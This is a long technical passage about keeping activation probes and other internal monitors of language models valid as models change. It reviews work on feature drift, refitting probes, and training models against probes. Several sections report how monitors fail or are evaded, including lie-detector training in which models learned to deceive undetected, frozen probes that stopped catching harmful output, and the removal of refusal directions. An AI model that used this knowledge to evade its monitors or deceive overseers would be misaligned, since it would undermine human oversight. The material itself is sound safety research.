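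Between the first and third checkpoints, Pythia's accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to over 90%. At 1 billion tokens, the features behind its answers included detectors for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", and for the word "woman". At 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, and at 286 billion, they included features for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance". BLOOM's early features were often specific to one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English, while many later ones were shared by several languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

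Pythia's accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, yet new features kept appearing. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly found that models learning tasks such as addition formed features while the loss was almost flat. Many of those features disappeared after the loss dropped.

Relative norm alone was not always a good guide to which features mattered. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much each checkpoint's answers depended on each feature, then checked both measures by removing features one at a time. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the rank correlation with the effect of removal was 0.93 for the estimates and only 0.32 for the relative norm. The gap was smaller in most other comparisons.

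A single dictionary fits distant checkpoints less well. The table shows how much the model's next-token loss rises when the rebuilt representation replaces the real one. Dead features are those of the 16,384 that never fired in the test.

| Checkpoints, in training tokens | Added loss, earlier | Added loss, later | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1 |
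| Pythia, 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.15 | 0.48 | 9 |
| OLMo, 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| OLMo, 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0 |
| OLMo, 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.16 | 0.35 | 425 |

An added loss of 0.48 means that the probability the model gives the right token is, on average, 1.6 times lower. Distance is not the only cause. Bayazit and colleagues point out that a barely trained model already has a high loss, so poor reconstruction adds less to it.

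### Strength, direction and firing

A feature can change in three ways that matter to a readout: its vector can change length, its vector can change direction, and the feature can start firing on different inputs.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features and their directions through 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most then lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. However, a feature's direction before step 1,000 was typically nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, so a probe frozen before that step would probably have been useless soon after it. The directions then changed slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000.

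Ge and colleagues fitted new linear probes at each snapshot to predict whether a feature was firing. The probes' error fell as the feature's direction vector grew longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This result is for native probes, which are fitted to the snapshot they read. For a frozen probe to stay accurate, the vector must also keep pointing the same way.

The same behaviour can also come to depend on different features. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", three features were each the largest contributor to the right verb form at different points in training.

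Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate dictionary at each of seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matched features across checkpoints if their firing on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature without a match as born or dead. In each model, about 50 features stayed matched through most of training. At step 1,000 these features already fired in much the same places as at the end, but their directions barely resembled the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, about as much as deleting the features (0.90 and 0.52).

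A feature can keep firing on the same tokens while a readout that uses its old direction detects almost nothing. Some of the apparent change in direction may come from training the dictionaries separately, but Ge and colleagues also found large changes early in the model's training when they used a single shared dictionary.

### Using the base model's dictionary on the chat model

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, so reusing an old one on the new model would help. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reconstructed chat models' activations with dictionaries trained on the base models. They scored the result on a scale where 0% is the loss with the activations set to zero and 100% is the loss with the real ones. On Mistral-7B, the base dictionary reached 98.85% and a dictionary trained on the chat model reached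 99.01%, according to the figures Tsatsos quotes. The scale makes the added loss look small, because setting the activations to zero raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The base dictionary's missing 1.15% is an added loss of about 0.10, though the chat model's own dictionary did hardly better.

The base dictionary failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights. The dictionaries also failed on tokens with extremely large activations, mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text. These made up less than 1% of tokens and are excluded from the Mistral figures. Fixing this second problem in the Mistral dictionary took 5 million more tokens of training, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary. However, Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the features were still as easy to interpret, which anyone following a readout's features would need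 to know. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* suggests that some individual features may carry over even on Gemma 2B, despite the poor overall score.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Base dictionaries rebuilt the chat models' activations on chat text 7% to 8% worse than the base models' activations on ordinary text. The change of text accounted for about 5%, and the change of model for 2% to 3%.

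The dictionary still fitted, but different features were firing. For the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features that fired in both models by the number that fired in either. The ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 features firing per token, the two models had between 18 and 67 in common. The overlap on the remaining tokens is presumably higher. Galichin and colleagues use the term *feature drift* for features that persist but fire on different inputs.

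They then examined refusal in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they listed the 64 features whose firing increased most from harmless to harmful requests, and only 5 features were on both lists. They built an approximate refusal direction from the chat model's list. Removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%, as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing a direction built from the base model's list lowered the share only to about 70%.

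This is good evidence that refusal uses features the base model already had. It is weaker evidence that nothing new was involved. The approximate direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true one, which leaves about three quarters of the true direction's squared length unexplained. The prompt formats also differed, since base models have no chat template.

### Shared features that look new

The crosscoder loss can make a feature look new when both models have it. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this happens.

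They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose that on some token a feature contributes an amount a to a model's activation and the crosscoder rebuilds an amount r of it. The loss from this feature is

(a − r)² + λr

which is smallest at r = a − λ/2, or at r = 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature that contributes 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model comes out as 4 and 0. The crosscoder now classes it as chat-only, although the base model uses it too.

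In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder stores one concept twice, as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. One shared feature with directions of length 1 in both models has a penalty of f·(1 + 1). Two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 in one model, have the same total penalty, f·1 + f·1, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

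To detect both problems, they measure how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's reconstructed activation and in the reconstruction error. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features that a standard crosscoder found between Gemma 2 2B and its chat version failed this test. *BatchTopK* fixes this by dropping the penalty on length and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, so storing a concept twice uses two places instead of one. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features passed. They included separate features for requests for harmful instructions and for stereotypes about groups of people, which a single refusal probe would lump together.

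Crosscoders can also err in the other direction. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that training on both models' errors at once favours features that serve both. After fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the changes are rare and small, so they hardly affect the rebuilding error and the crosscoder tends to ignore them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term for the difference between the models:

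‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old)·f‖²

This term includes only features outside a reserved shared group, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. In ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for instance by training them on false facts, the method found features that controlled the altered behaviour. It did about as well as a simpler method that examines activation differences without a dictionary.

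Equal lengths don't guarantee a shared feature either. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models of different designs and found features that had similar lengths in both but pointed in exactly opposite directions. Anyone classifying features should therefore compare directions as well.

### Following the features under a readout

For a linear probe, a dictionary shows exactly how much each feature adds to the score. Substituting the rebuilt representation into w·x + b gives

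score = Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·(x − x̂) + constant

The gap between the average harmful and the average harmless score splits up the same way. Feature i contributes w·dᵢ times the difference in its average firing, and the second term covers whatever the dictionary missed. The owner can list the features that make up most of the gap and recompute their shares after each update. The numbers in this example are invented:

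| Source of the gap | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for dangerous requests | 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 | 1.0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8 |
| Feature for alarming words | 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4 | 1.0 × (1.5 − 0.3) = 1.2 |
| Missed by the dictionary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first feature has turned partly away from w, and the second now fires more on harmful prompts. The total is the same, so the AUC is unchanged if the scatter of the scores is too. But the probe now depends mostly on alarming words, and an accuracy test would reveal this only if it included enough harmless prompts containing them.

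The kind of change also suggests the remedy:

- If a feature has turned, a map or a refit should restore the probe.
- If it has faded, refitting may not help, and the owner has to look for the information at another layer or position.
- If it fires on different inputs, the owner should read those inputs before trusting the old labels.
- If it has split, the probe may follow only one of the parts. Ge and colleagues saw splits only rarely, among features that fire often.

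Some of these changes might be predictable. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that SAE features were much better than raw activations for predicting which dimensions fine-tuning would shift.

A crosscoder alone can't distinguish a changed firing pattern from a new feature, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. It computes one set of feature activations, f, per token for both models, so it can't record that a feature fires in one model but not the other. Galichin and colleagues ran the base dictionary on each model separately, which does show changes in firing. But that dictionary has no entries for new features, so an owner would want to use both methods.

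The part of the activations that the dictionary misses is a larger blind spot. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues left roughly 10% to 20% of the variation in activations unexplained. Minder and colleagues measured what this can hide by adding parts of the chat model's activations to the base model's and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over full responses, all the crosscoder's features together closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the unexplained part of the chat activations closed slightly more. Training a dictionary to rebuild activations also gives it little incentive to learn the low-variance directions that some probes rely on. If the "missed" row is large, the list of features explains little about the probe.

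The feature labels are uncertain too. Bayazit and colleagues call their annotation partly subjective and note that a model may use concepts people have no words for.

No paper discussed here tried this procedure on a working safety probe, so nobody knows how often it would give useful warning. It also takes much more work than refitting the probe. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on a data-centre graphics card to compare two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and 12 hours to compare three. They expect difficulties above 7 billion parameters. The extra work could be worthwhile when a probe has failed for no obvious reason.

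## Refitting the readout as the representation moves

Refitting a linear probe takes little time, but deciding where to get the labels and how often to refit is harder.

### Where the labels come from

The original labelled texts are the most useful thing to keep, because the owner can run them through every later model. Stored activations are specific to the model that produced them and need a map before they can be used with another.

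Stored labels that describe the input stay correct when the model changes. For model behavior, such as sycophancy, someone has to label the new model's own answers. The readout's owner also needs new labels when the traffic changes, for instance when users start pasting in whole code repositories.

A language model can label inputs more cheaply than people can, but the probe may learn its mistakes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out requests for help with cyberattacks. It flagged only 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, and it missed 8.6% of short attacks. Human labels have limits too, especially when the new model categorizes things differently.

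The owner can adjust a readout without labels by using the readout's own outputs, but this can work only under conditions that a language model update may not meet.

### What a refit involves in production

Findings by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. They also used the validation data to set the threshold, based on a weighted error that gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions.

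All of this has to be repeated when the probe moves to a new model. The random starts matter because a single refit can come out better or worse than the old probe by luck. The probe's design mattered more, though. The median run of the best design had a weighted test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a linear probe on averaged activations, while choosing the best of 100 runs lowered the error by a median of 0.003.

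The table compares four native probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier. The rewritten attacks are ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
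| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Sliding-window attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt, even though it was fitted on the model it monitored. A native readout is the right upper benchmark for a transferred one, but it can perform poorly itself, and refitting it on the same examples will reproduce the same gaps. Adding long prompts to the training data closed this gap but made training 22 times as expensive, and the owner would incur that expense again at each refit. The sliding-window probe avoids most of that expense. It averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average, so even a million harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt don't dilute the score of a short attack.

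Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Flash, which judged only the requests where the probe was unsure. Sending Flash about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. After a model update, an owner could send Flash a larger share until someone has tested the refitted probe.

The main text of their paper gives no schedule for refitting across Gemini releases, and there is little public information on how other developers handle this. The need for such a schedule is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic wants better monitors of internal activations because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. This makes an outdated monitor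 harder to notice, because there is less written reasoning to compare it with.

Some newer readouts also take far more work to refit than a probe. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They did this for three Claude models. Both language models start as copies of the model under study, so a new model would ordinarily need a new pair. The training needs no labels because the target is the activation itself. But it does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so good reconstruction after a refit does not guarantee that the words still mean what they did.

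### Replaying old examples during training

Sometimes the model and its readout can learn from the stored examples together. This is common in *continual learning*, where a network learns a series of tasks and must stay good at the earlier ones. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image network on one set of ImageNet classes after another. After each set, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network and measured how far the images' representations had moved.

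The amount of drift depended on the method used to preserve the network's old skills. *Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. At the strength Si and Qin used, it almost froze the representation, and the network learned later tasks poorly. *Learning without Forgetting*, which trains the network to preserve its old outputs, led to moderate drift. *Experience replay* mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. It preserved the old skills best, although the representation kept drifting.

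Replay worked the same way in a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. Over 18 tasks, accuracy on tasks already learned nearly always stayed at 0.95 or above. Yet activity during the same trial correlated at only 0.59 between the most distant checkpoints, and the time courses of single units at about 0.43.

In effect, replay keeps refitting the later layers to the representation they read. An external probe stays fixed unless its owner refits it too. Si and Qin did not test frozen probes, and we can't tell from a correlation of 0.59 how well one would have done.

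Si and Qin also tried penalizing changes to the first task's representation. A stronger penalty reduced drift, and accuracy on the first task held up, but the network learned new tasks less well. This is a reason to let the representation move and refit the readout, though not a conclusive one. As they acknowledge, another kind of constraint might suppress drift while interfering less with new learning.

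### Stored prototypes and memory states

A readout may consist of stored vectors instead of weights. Some classifiers keep one prototype (the average embedding) per class and assign each new input to the class with the nearest prototype. When the representation changes, the prototypes become outdated, and recomputing them requires the old examples, which may be gone.

The owner can estimate how far a prototype p has moved by running current inputs x₁, x₂, … through both models:

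p_new = p + Σ aᵢ(φ_new(xᵢ) − φ_old(xᵢ)) / Σ aᵢ

The weight aᵢ is larger the closer φ_old(xᵢ) lies to p. If one input with weight 0.8 moved by (0.2, 0.1) and another with weight 0.2 moved by (0.4, 0.3), the prototype moves by (0.24, 0.14). Continual-learning researchers call this *semantic drift compensation*. It needs no labels, but it assumes that neighbouring inputs move together, which is doubtful if the current inputs all lie far from the old class or if the update has moved parts of the class in different directions.

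Reinforcement learning agents with recurrent networks have a similar problem. Such an agent summarises what it has seen in a *memory state*. It learns from old experience by replaying recorded stretches of play, and for each stretch it needs the memory state from its start. A state saved during play becomes less accurate as training changes the network. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and used the results to build an agent called R2D2.

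One of their remedies is *burn-in*. The current network first runs through a lead-in stretch of old observations, without learning from them, to rebuild its memory state. It then learns from the steps that follow. This resembles the search method of Zhao and colleagues, which re-embeds only the items that a query needs. With R2D2's original settings, a batch has 64 recordings, each with 40 lead-in steps and 80 learning steps, and two copies of the network process every step. That makes

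2 × 64 × (40 + 80) = 15,360

passes through the image encoder, a third of them for the lead-in.

The alternative is to store encodings that cannot go stale. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) feed the recurrent layer with encodings from a fixed image classifier. The agent computes each encoding once and stores it, while a separate, trainable encoder processes the current observation. Each batch takes 512 encoder passes and updates 256 value estimates, or two passes per estimate. R2D2 takes three passes per estimate, but its batches update 5,120 estimates, so comparing passes per batch overstates the saving. The method also lets batch size and history length vary independently, which suits a single desktop computer.

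Clark and colleagues also tested stored encodings from the agent's own changing encoder and found that staleness reduced performance only slightly. The recurrent layer kept training on these encodings, so it probably learned to tolerate the mismatch. The result is therefore weak evidence that a frozen readout could tolerate it too.

### How often to refit

If a model changes only with each release, the owner can test the readout at each release and refit it when it fails. A model that trains continuously needs a schedule, and a simple calculation shows what the interval depends on. Suppose that a refit costs C and makes the readout as good as it can be. Afterwards its squared error grows by q per day, as it would if the representation drifted at random, and each unit of error costs k per day. With a refit every T days, the average error is qT/2, and the total cost per day is

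C/T + kqT/2

This is lowest when

T = √(2C/(kq))

With C = 50 and kq = 1, the best interval is ten days. If drift becomes four times as fast, the best interval halves. If the representation keeps moving in one direction, the squared error grows with the square of time, so long gaps are more harmful than this formula implies.

The brain seems to face a similar problem, and neuroscientists have measured how much correction a readout there would need. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from mice that had learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The mice's behaviour stayed much the same, but neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation, gradually changed where in the maze they fired. This *representational drift* doesn't have to destroy the information that a population carries.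 *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* (Chen and Padmanabhan, 2026), for instance, models a smell circuit in which new neurons keep changing how single cells encode odours, while the population still represents the same odours.

A linear readout fitted to one day's neural activity located the mouse in a 4.5-metre maze with an average error of 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Such readouts performed worse the more days separated fitting and testing.

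Rule and colleagues then measured how closely the drift aligned with two sets of directions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment. The drift scored 0.29 to 0.43 against the directions in which activity varied from trial to trial at the same place, and 0.11 to 0.24 against those in which activity varied with the mouse's position. Random drift would rarely have scored above 0.10 on the second comparison. So the drift aligned more with directions that matter less to the readout, but enough of it fell along the directions that matter more to break a fixed readout eventually.

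A single readout fitted to all the days in a one- to two-week period did only slightly worse than a separate readout fitted to each day. Simulated random drift of the same size as the real drift degraded such a readout much faster. Someone maintaining a language model probe could similarly fit one probe to activations from several checkpoints, which should favour directions that have stayed stable so far.

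To find out how much adjustment would close the remaining gap, Rule and colleagues fitted a separate readout M_d for each day d while penalising changes from one day to the next. With x_d for the mouse's position and z_d for the neural activity, they minimised

(1 − λ) Σ‖x_d − M_d·z_d‖² + λ Σ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖²

At λ = 0, each day gets its own best readout, and as λ approaches 1, the weights hardly change. Changing the weights by about 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the readouts fitted separately each day.

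They also tested a rule that corrects the weights a little after every observation:

w ← w + η(x − w·z)z

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and η sets the size of each correction. A small η lets the readout fall behind the drift, while a large one makes it follow noise. In one example, the weights changed by about 10% a day, and the error stayed within 3% of the error of a readout fitted to all days together. With random drift, the weights would have had to change by 93% a day to match the performance on the real data. Pooling 1,238 neurons from different mice reduced the necessary change to less than 4% a day, because the readout was spread across more inputs.

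These results favour frequent small corrections when drift is gradual and follows a pattern. But the rule requires the mouse's true position as a label at every step.

### Correcting a readout without labels

In *Self-healing codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2022) used simulations to study how a readout could keep up with drift without an outside error signal. They simulated 100 input neurons, each firing most strongly at one place on a circular track, and a readout neuron that had learned to respond to one place. They then gave the input neurons new preferred places, one at a time.

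With fixed weights, the readout's response grew weaker, but at first it still peaked at the right place. If 5 of the 100 inputs have changed, the other 95 still point to the old location. The readout's own output is therefore a usable label for relearning the five. Rule and O'Leary's learning rule does roughly this:

Δw ∝ δ(average of x·y − c·w) − ρ·w

Here x is the activity of the inputs, y is the readout's output, and c and ρ control how quickly unused weights decay. The product x·y strengthens the inputs that are active when the readout is active (*Hebbian learning*). The factor δ measures how far the output's variability has fallen below its original level, so the readout relearns mainly when its response has faded.

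With this rule, the readout kept its preferred place even after every input had changed twice. When the readout could become more sensitive but could not relearn its weights, it eventually jumped to a random new place. Resetting a harm probe's threshold has the same limitation, because it leaves the probe's direction w unchanged.

The self-correcting readouts also failed in longer simulations with added noise. They moved from their original places towards those that caused the most variation in the inputs. Making the readouts compete kept all parts of the track covered, but individual readouts sometimes swapped places. The most stable versions used an internal model of how the readouts normally vary together to correct any readout that became inconsistent with the others.

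That internal model was fixed, and Rule and O'Leary did not address how a brain would learn or update it. They also warn that the model's biased predictions can enter the readout's weights, and that correction fails if it is so infrequent that a lot of drift builds up in between.

All the readouts can also shift slowly around the circular track together, keeping the same relations to one another. Every readout then indicates the wrong place, but there is no inconsistency for the internal model to correct. This can't happen in a T-shaped maze, because its parts are not interchangeable. For a harm probe, the equivalent danger is another concept that produces similar scores and a similar number of alarms, because internal consistency alone can't distinguish that concept from harm.

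### How a readout can follow its own errors

Label-free refitting can correct the two-dimensional harm probe, which uses only the first number. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests are equally common and that an update rotates the class means by 30°. The owner uses the old probe to label the new activations, then sets w to the average activation of the flagged requests minus that of the rest. Most of the labels are right, and the errors partly average out, so the new probe is less than 3° from the correct direction.

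Whether refitting keeps the probe accurate depends more on the size of each step than on the total rotation. If the update rotates the means by 100° at once, the old probe labels only 36% of requests correctly. Repeated refitting then turns it until it points in exactly the wrong direction and flags the harmless requests. If the same 100° comes in four steps of 25°, with a refit after each, the probe stays within about 2° of the correct direction.

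Label-free refitting can also ruin a probe when the model hasn't changed at all. Suppose that the second number now records alarming wording, which is +3 in half of all requests and −3 in the other half, regardless of whether they are harmful, plus the same noise as before. The probe starts with a small error, tilted by 5° towards wording:

| Refits on its own labels | Tilt towards alarming wording |
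|---|---|
| 0 | 5° |
| 1 | 11° |
| 2 | 37° |
| 3 | 89° |

After three refits, the probe detects alarming wording and is nearly useless for detecting harm. It flags half of all requests throughout, so counting alarms would not reveal the problem. As in Rule and O'Leary's long simulations, refitting a readout to its own output pulls it toward whatever varies most. If wording were at ±2 instead of ±3, the 5° tilt would slowly shrink.

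Label-free correction is therefore reasonable only when each step is small enough that the old readout still classifies most cases correctly. A developer who saves intermediate checkpoints can make the steps smaller by refitting at each one, but a customer who receives only finished releases cannot. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35°, which would be manageable in the two-dimensional example. However, real classes overlap more than the classes in that example, and the probes already responded partly to alarming words.

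The representation also has to be redundant, so that enough unchanged parts remain to correct the changed ones. If a probe relies on a single feature and an update alters it, no other features are available to correct the probe. The task also has to stay the same. In Rule and O'Leary's simulations, the track stayed fixed while the neurons changed, and the population always carried the same information about it. If an update splits the concept or removes it, a self-correcting readout will still settle on something, and its scores may look normal.

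A modest set of labelled examples kept out of every refit guards against most of these failures, provided the examples distinguish harm from alarming wording. The owner should compare each refitted probe with the original labels as well as with the previous probe, because small changes can each pass a comparison with the last version and still add up. This matters even more if the model is also being trained to satisfy the readout.

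## When the readout also trains the model

An ordinary update changes the representation for reasons unrelated to the readout, and most of the movement is in directions that don't affect the readout's score. This helps explain why Tsatsos's frozen probes lost so little AUC under rotations of up to 35°. Training on the probe's score removes this protection. For a linear probe with score w·h + b, the gradient with respect to h is w, so training that lowers the score pushes activations along −w, where all of the movement changes the score.

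In the two-dimensional example, suppose training shifts harmful and harmless requests alike by −3 along the first axis. The probe's AUC stays the same, but at the old threshold it flags almost no harmful requests. The model could also have lowered the score by no longer doing anything harmful, and we can't distinguish the two outcomes from the score alone.

### A probe in the loss

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests which outcome training produces. At each step the model writes answers to harmful and benign prompts, the probe scores every token of the answers, and training updates the model to reduce

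loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

Here z is the probe's score for a token, and a positive score marks the token as harmful or dishonest. The first term is a margin penalty that is zero when the score is −1 or lower. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and β sets its weight. If there are several probes, their penalties are summed.

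The researchers compared three regimes:

- **Frozen:** the probe never changes.
- **Continuously updated:** after each model update, the probe trains further from its current weights.
- **Retrained:** after each model update, a new probe starts from scratch.

For harmfulness, both kinds of refitting ran the same 750 harmful and 750 benign labelled answers through the current model. This is ordinary refitting, except that the model is also being trained against the probe.

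They trained two models to be less harmful: a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. They trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B to be more honest. The detector was either one linear probe or a group of probes that flags a token if any probe in it does. Some groups read nonlinear features of the activations.

With frozen probes, the probe loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type. Harmfulness is scored with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much usable help an answer gives to a harmful request. The table shows scores on 40 further harmful prompts. For each run, the researchers picked the version that did best on a separate prompt set while keeping at least 95% of the model's general ability.

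| Training signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 nonlinear probes, retrained | 0.05 | 0.22 |

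Refitting matters much more than the type of probe. Neither way of refitting is consistently better than the other.

The frozen probes failed much as in the two-dimensional example. Harmful and harmless activations moved across the fixed boundary together but stayed separable from each other. Shire and Kim measured the same kind of threshold failure after ordinary updates, but here training caused it directly.

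The updated and retrained probes turned by up to 90° from their starting direction. By the cosine rule, a probe at 90° keeps none of its separation, but this angle probably exaggerates how far the concept moved. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports that even probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model had low cosine similarity to one another. Tsatsos measured the direction between class averages, which is steadier than a probe's fitted weights, so the 35° and 90° are not directly comparable.

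### More honest answers, but few refusals

To measure honesty, the researchers used 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. In MASK, a model is asked plainly what it believes and then pressured to say something else, and the score is how often the second answer is consistent with the first. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. Asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained version objected that the animal was real.

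These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same MASK prompts they report results on. The harmfulness results don't have this problem, since the final test used different prompts.

The harmfulness training had a different drawback. The probe penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and the trained models rarely refused. In the selected versions with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers. The models often reinterpreted the request as a harmless one. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions produced a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. Many answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text such as endless repetition, which StrongREJECT also scores as harmless.

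The models remained usable on benign requests. They refused at most 6% of safe XSTest prompts, and their benchmark results stayed close to those of the original models.

Further training on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content undid the improvement. The harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the standard Llama 3 8B, with its usual safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the later training overrode a small set of added weights. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains against a probe has to retest both the probe and the model's behaviour after every later update.

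### Can a fresh probe still detect the property?

After training with updated probes, the researchers fitted linear probes from scratch. These detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models, and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. On other datasets, most AUCs changed by 0.02 or less, though one fell from 0.97 to 0.91. New probes also worked after training against frozen probes.

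So the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text. But the main test applied the fresh probes to answers from a labelled dataset, not to the trained models' own answers. A model can represent harm in text it reads even if its representations don't reveal whether it is concealing something in text it writes. On the MASK prompts, where the trained models became more honest, linear probes did poorly both before training (0.73) and after (0.69 to 0.72).

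These scores are hard to interpret. In one example, which began as a bomb request and ended in a dessert recipe, the fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it could equally mean that the probe responds to alarming words, as Tsatsos's probes partly did.

Wehner and Fritz also found that new probes work after training, though they ran each experiment only once, on a model with a billion parameters. When they added a frozen toxicity probe to the loss, new probes had an AUC of 0.957 to 0.973 afterwards, about the same as after training without a probe. Toxic answers fell only from 38% to 35%. In a second experiment, they used probe scores to choose the better of two answers and trained the model to prefer it. That cut toxic answers from 23% to about 15%, and new probes reached an AUC of 0.926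 with one training probe and 0.992 with ten. Using a text classifier to choose the answers cut toxicity further, to 11%, but new probes reached only 0.770, so a developer can weaken a readout without training on the model's activations.

### Scores used as labels or rewards

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, also kept the detector out of the loss. They fitted a linear lie detector to a model's activations and used it to help label training answers. An honest answer was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector caught a random share p of lies, the average lie would be worth

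2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

and honesty would pay better once p exceeded one third. But detectors don't miss lies at random, and training can favour whatever kind of lie they miss.

Some models trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, deceived in over 85% of cases while evading the detector. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or a strong KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training on fixed pairs of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

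The detector always read the activations of the original model, so the representation it relied on could not change. The models that evaded it did so through the text they wrote. A fixed representation therefore isn't enough to keep a readout valid once the readout's score affects training.

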